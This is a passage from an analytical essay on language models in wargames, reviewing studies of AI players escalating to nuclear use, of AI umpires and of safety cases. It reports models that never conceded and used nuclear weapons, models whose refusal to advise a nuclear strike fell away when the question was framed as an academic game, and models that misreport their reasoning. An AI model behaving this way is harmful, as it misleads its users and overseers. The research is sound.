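The organisers then decide which actions to permit. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced *Snow Globe*, a program for automating wargames in which players write whatever they like. Other designers give the model a menu of actions. Menus make results easy to count, but they leave out actions the designers didn't anticipate, such as bribing a cleaner to count the machines.

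If a language model plays both the company and the requesting government in one conversation, both roles can draw on information about the hidden training run. Each role needs its own conversation, containing only what that player should know.

A model can also adjudicate. It receives a move, the arguments for and against it, and any rules, then returns the odds of success or a result, usually with reasons. If it returns odds, ordinary software can roll the dice.

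The third job is preparing games and analysing the notes from them. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suggest using models to draft scenarios and injects, prepare answers to questions players might ask, and check scenarios for contradictions before play. After the game, a model can search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players' reasons didn't match their decisions. People still make all the decisions in the game, and an organiser can check the model's work before using it.

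Some games include both language models and human players, as CSIS's Red Kraken did. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had an off-the-shelf AI system play Russia against NATO defence attachés in an invented Arctic crisis, to test whether it could play a credible adversary. According to the institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the organisers gave the AI a weighted model of Russia's priorities, its institutions and its limits on escalation. The weighting reflects the institute's own view of Russia, so attachés who share that view may find the AI convincing even if Moscow would act differently.

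### The first comparisons

In one of the first well-known tests, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had AI agents control eight countries, using five different models in turn, and scored how far each country's actions escalated. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons, according to the team's policy brief, *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (Stanford HAI, 2024). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that arms races began even from neutral starting conditions.

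The most aggressive model was the only one trained without human feedback, a method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. This suggests that such training restrains models, but that one model may have differed from the others in many other ways. The test had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better.

In 2024, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 107 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and asked language models to simulate the same teams. The two sets of responses agreed considerably overall, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. They also differed from the experts on individual actions, which is a serious drawback for treaty work because drafters need to know whether a ministry will strike a particular figure out of a letter. The problem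 may not be new. Lamparth and colleagues note that earlier American computer players seemed more "rational" than people but used nuclear weapons more.

Both teams had their models pick from preset options, as *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) observes.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

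In every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both players chose at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words without numbers. The software let the players' memory of old events fade, except for major betrayals. It occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and told only the player whose action had changed.

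| Model | Made nuclear threats or alerts | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 14% |

These percentages are calculated separately for each player. Panda and Reddie put the share of games with tactical nuclear use at 95 percent, which is compatible with the table because a game counts as nuclear if even one player uses a nuclear weapon. Payne uses the same figure for the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or alerts, which are milder than nuclear use.

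None of the models chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of their choices. At least under these prompts, they would be very poor stand-ins for treaty negotiators because they are too unwilling to concede. Organisers of negotiation simulations worry about the opposite problem with human players, who may concede too easily.

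GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may be dangerous in another. That seems right, although the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the study can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. The result is much harder to apply to governments, because the models in the games with a deadline knew which turn was last, as SIGNAL's players did.

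Some of the other findings came partly from the rules and the prompts. In both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, the model had chosen a lesser action, a final warning in one and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other, which the accident rule then escalated. The models' talk of a closing window of opportunity, which Payne counts as support for a theory about rising powers, repeated what the designer had told them. One model wrote in its notes that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again".

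The same problem applies to the study's nickname for Gemini, "The Madman". Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns, compared with 14 percent for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. But the prompts described the leader of one of the two countries as unpredictable. The models seem to differ, but the prompts probably exaggerated the difference.

### Where the escalation comes from

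League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected their own AI players to escalate too. They put two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute into a crisis and let the players set their own aims. The countries staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. They then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons.

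Panda and Reddie blamed models' preference for escalation on their training texts. Classic works on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, and few explain how to accept defeat. Governments also overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for why League and Dawson's players avoided war until somebody changed their objective.

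The two experiments differed in at least two ways:

| | Players choose their own aims | The game sets an aim |
|---|---|---|
| Players write any move | League and Dawson's first two cases: no war | League and Dawson's third case: nuclear use |
| Players pick from a menu | Neither study tried this | Payne: frequent nuclear use |

The top row suggests that the objective matters most, but each of League and Dawson's cases had only a few runs. They propose testing all four combinations with one scenario and one fixed version of a model, which would take a few hundred runs. The empty cell would be particularly informative because, if players who choose their own aims still escalate when they have a menu, the menu itself may be contributing to the escalation.

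Other tests show that prompt wording matters too. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and three Chinese models, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more after prompts that primed them for coercion, while prompts that stressed norms reduced escalation greatly. The paper counts harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation, so its rates can't be compared with Payne's.

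*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same history of nine rounds between two invented countries, varying only the language of the prompt. Each model then chooses a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. The paper's full title recommends asking in Japanese. The player's country has nuclear weapons and its rival doesn't, and a launch wins the game outright, so a model may launch simply because it has found the winning move. Differences between languages are still informative because the rules are the same in each.

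In that experiment, several of the nine models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the researchers presented the question as a move in an academic game. A model's behaviour in a wargame is therefore uncertain evidence even of what the same model would advise in a real crisis.

Repetition doesn't remove any of these problems. If coercion priming had no effect in the Greenland game, a difference as large as the one the researchers found would turn up less than once in 10^300 experiments, but that probability is so small mainly because they ran the game so many times. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one model to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise average that is still wrong. Adding models from other companies helps only if they have different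 biases, and they were probably trained on many of the same books.

### Testing the AI umpire

Epstein's experiment showed that a figure in the rulebook makes AI umpires more consistent. Epstein also looked at how their rulings affect a game's conclusions, using an exercise about the aftermath of the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in. The players followed a fixed script, so any change in a result had to come from the umpire.

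In one case, a player gave an action a 60 percent chance of success and the twenty-sided die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the player's estimate became a target of 9 and good arguments added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to set its own odds, chose a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed on the same roll.

Across all 378 actions, a panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The total number of successes rose by only eight, so an organiser checking whether the umpires were too generous overall would have seen almost no effect.

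Such changes matter less when many rulings support a conclusion. The exercise's finding that the players adopted a condition on releasing future AI agents depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games under every umpire's first run, and in eight when one umpire ruled again. The finding that the next generation of agents resumed the earlier agents' work depended on only 15 rulings. It held in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel.

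The panel's answers didn't show which rulings were doubtful. The models on the panel never reported enough uncertainty to count as "not sure" in 1,511 rulings, and wide disagreement among them didn't predict which outcomes would change. A panel of models may not be able to reveal questions worth studying the way a split vote among Mouat's human voters can.

Epstein wants organisers to publish an "adjudication statement" that gives the umpire's exact instructions, the model and software used, how often the umpire contradicts itself on a second run, and how many rulings each conclusion depends on. Organisers of games with human umpires could easily publish the number of rulings too. The experiment measured only consistency, because it had no human umpires or correct answers for comparison.

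### A safety case before anyone acts

*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on language models in open-ended wargames. Two members of that team, Mark Riedl and Matlin, have since taken a much firmer position. In *Position* (2026), they argue that no game that uses language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or a crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence and open to checking by outsiders, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They don't think ordinary benchmarks can provide that evidence, and they don't count a wargame as a safety case.

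Their worry is that the same kind of system can write both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. They name five ways for this to go wrong, which might look like this in the clarification game:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | A minister who always opposed the ten-day limit presents that opinion as the result of a thousand games. |
| Adjudication opacity | The umpire rules that the satellite pictures prove nothing, and nobody can find out why. |
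| Role collapse | The model playing the security ministry forgets its interests and helpfully hands over the power figure. |
| Escalation through adjudication | The umpire describes an unclear picture as proof, and the requesting government reacts to a crisis that no player caused. |
| Failure of strategic imagination | The host sends the same vague letter in every run, because that is the familiar story. |

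There is some evidence for most of these. Epstein's umpires gave reasons for their rulings but often ruled differently the second time. Payne's accident rule was ordinary software, but it shows how adjudication can turn a limited strike into all-out war. Payne also reads the comparison by Lamparth and colleagues as showing that models can't represent meaningful differences between opponents, which is close to role collapse. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier.

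Decision laundering depends on the people who use a game and doesn't require AI. The Heritage Foundation used three games with human players to support a position on New START that it already held.

### Whether human games are any better

League and Dawson therefore want to judge AI players against human play rather than perfection. Human players also bring biases that organisers can't fully control, and human designers can fix the outcome in advance. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that conventional scenarios are expensive to build and tend to pull players towards the worst case. CSIS isn't neutral, since it develops AI games itself, but the last-round attacks in several human games support its claim about worst cases.

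AI games can also be easier to inspect. The Pentagon took eleven years to release part of Van Riper's report on Millennium Challenge, whereas Payne published the code and results of the nuclear games. The results include about 780,000 words of the models' reasoning, roughly three times the length of the recorded discussions of Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. A critic can change one sentence in a prompt and run the games again.

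But a long record doesn't necessarily explain a decision. League and Dawson acknowledge that models can reason inconsistently and misreport their reasoning. Companies also update their models, so a critic who repeats the experiment a year later may be testing a different model. Researchers can avoid this by keeping their own copy of a model, but the newest ones are often available only through the company's servers.

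Panda and Reddie point out that players also bring unwritten professional knowledge to a game. No model could have read it, but organisers can ask players about it afterwards. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that could mirror human decisions wouldn't capture how weird people are. One example is the angry observer who called a press conference during a British trial inspection. A model could have written that scene on request, but the organisers learned from it because nobody had asked for it.

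Human games also have faults, so it is inconsistent to accept a single human game as proof while rejecting every AI game. That doesn't make AI players a substitute for officials, because the two may still produce different results. Requiring a safety case seems reasonable when a game could directly influence a crisis response or the text of a treaty. It is excessive for a game that only looks for loopholes, because a lawyer can check a loophole by reading the clause.

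### Where models can help

One of the best uses of language models is therefore to search for neglected moves before human play. The drafters of the clarification rule could run 200 games with several models, let the players write any move, and collect everything the host tries. Suppose that in three of those games the host meets the ten-day limit by sending 40,000 pages of raw meter readings. The 1.5 percent rate does not predict how often a real host would do this, but the drafters can see that their text allows it, and they can use a human game to find out how officials would respond. Finding no new moves would offer little reassurance, since the models may all have missed the same one. To test the method, organisers could give the models' list to half of the groups designing human games and see whether those groups find more faults in the clause than the others.

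An AI umpire can give a useful second opinion if it starts from a figure in the rulebook and a person makes the final decision. If the AI and human umpires disagree, the organisers can stop and look for the assumption behind the disagreement. They shouldn't treat agreement as confirmation, because both umpires may be relying on the same mistaken rulebook.

Models can also legitimately play themselves. *MA-Bench* (2026) notes that the US Defense Department has moved from studying generative AI to testing it in operations and administration, while researchers have mostly studied models' behaviour in wargames rather than their competence. If the host's foreign ministry would in reality ask a model to draft its answer, the game should include that model. Riedl and Matlin likewise think open-ended games are suitable today for stress-testing AI agents that influence decisions. In the clarification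 game, organisers could give the model the same facts on day two and day nine and ask for its advice each time, to see whether the deadline alone makes the advice more aggressive.

The evidence doesn't support using models to estimate how often a real host would refuse an inspection, whether a government would sign a treaty, or whether the treaty would deter cheating. Researchers would first have to show that models can predict such decisions. Disputes that are still open would be a fairer test than Green's eight conflicts, whose outcomes may be in a model's training data. Researchers would record the predictions of both models and human role-players before anyone knows how the disputes end.
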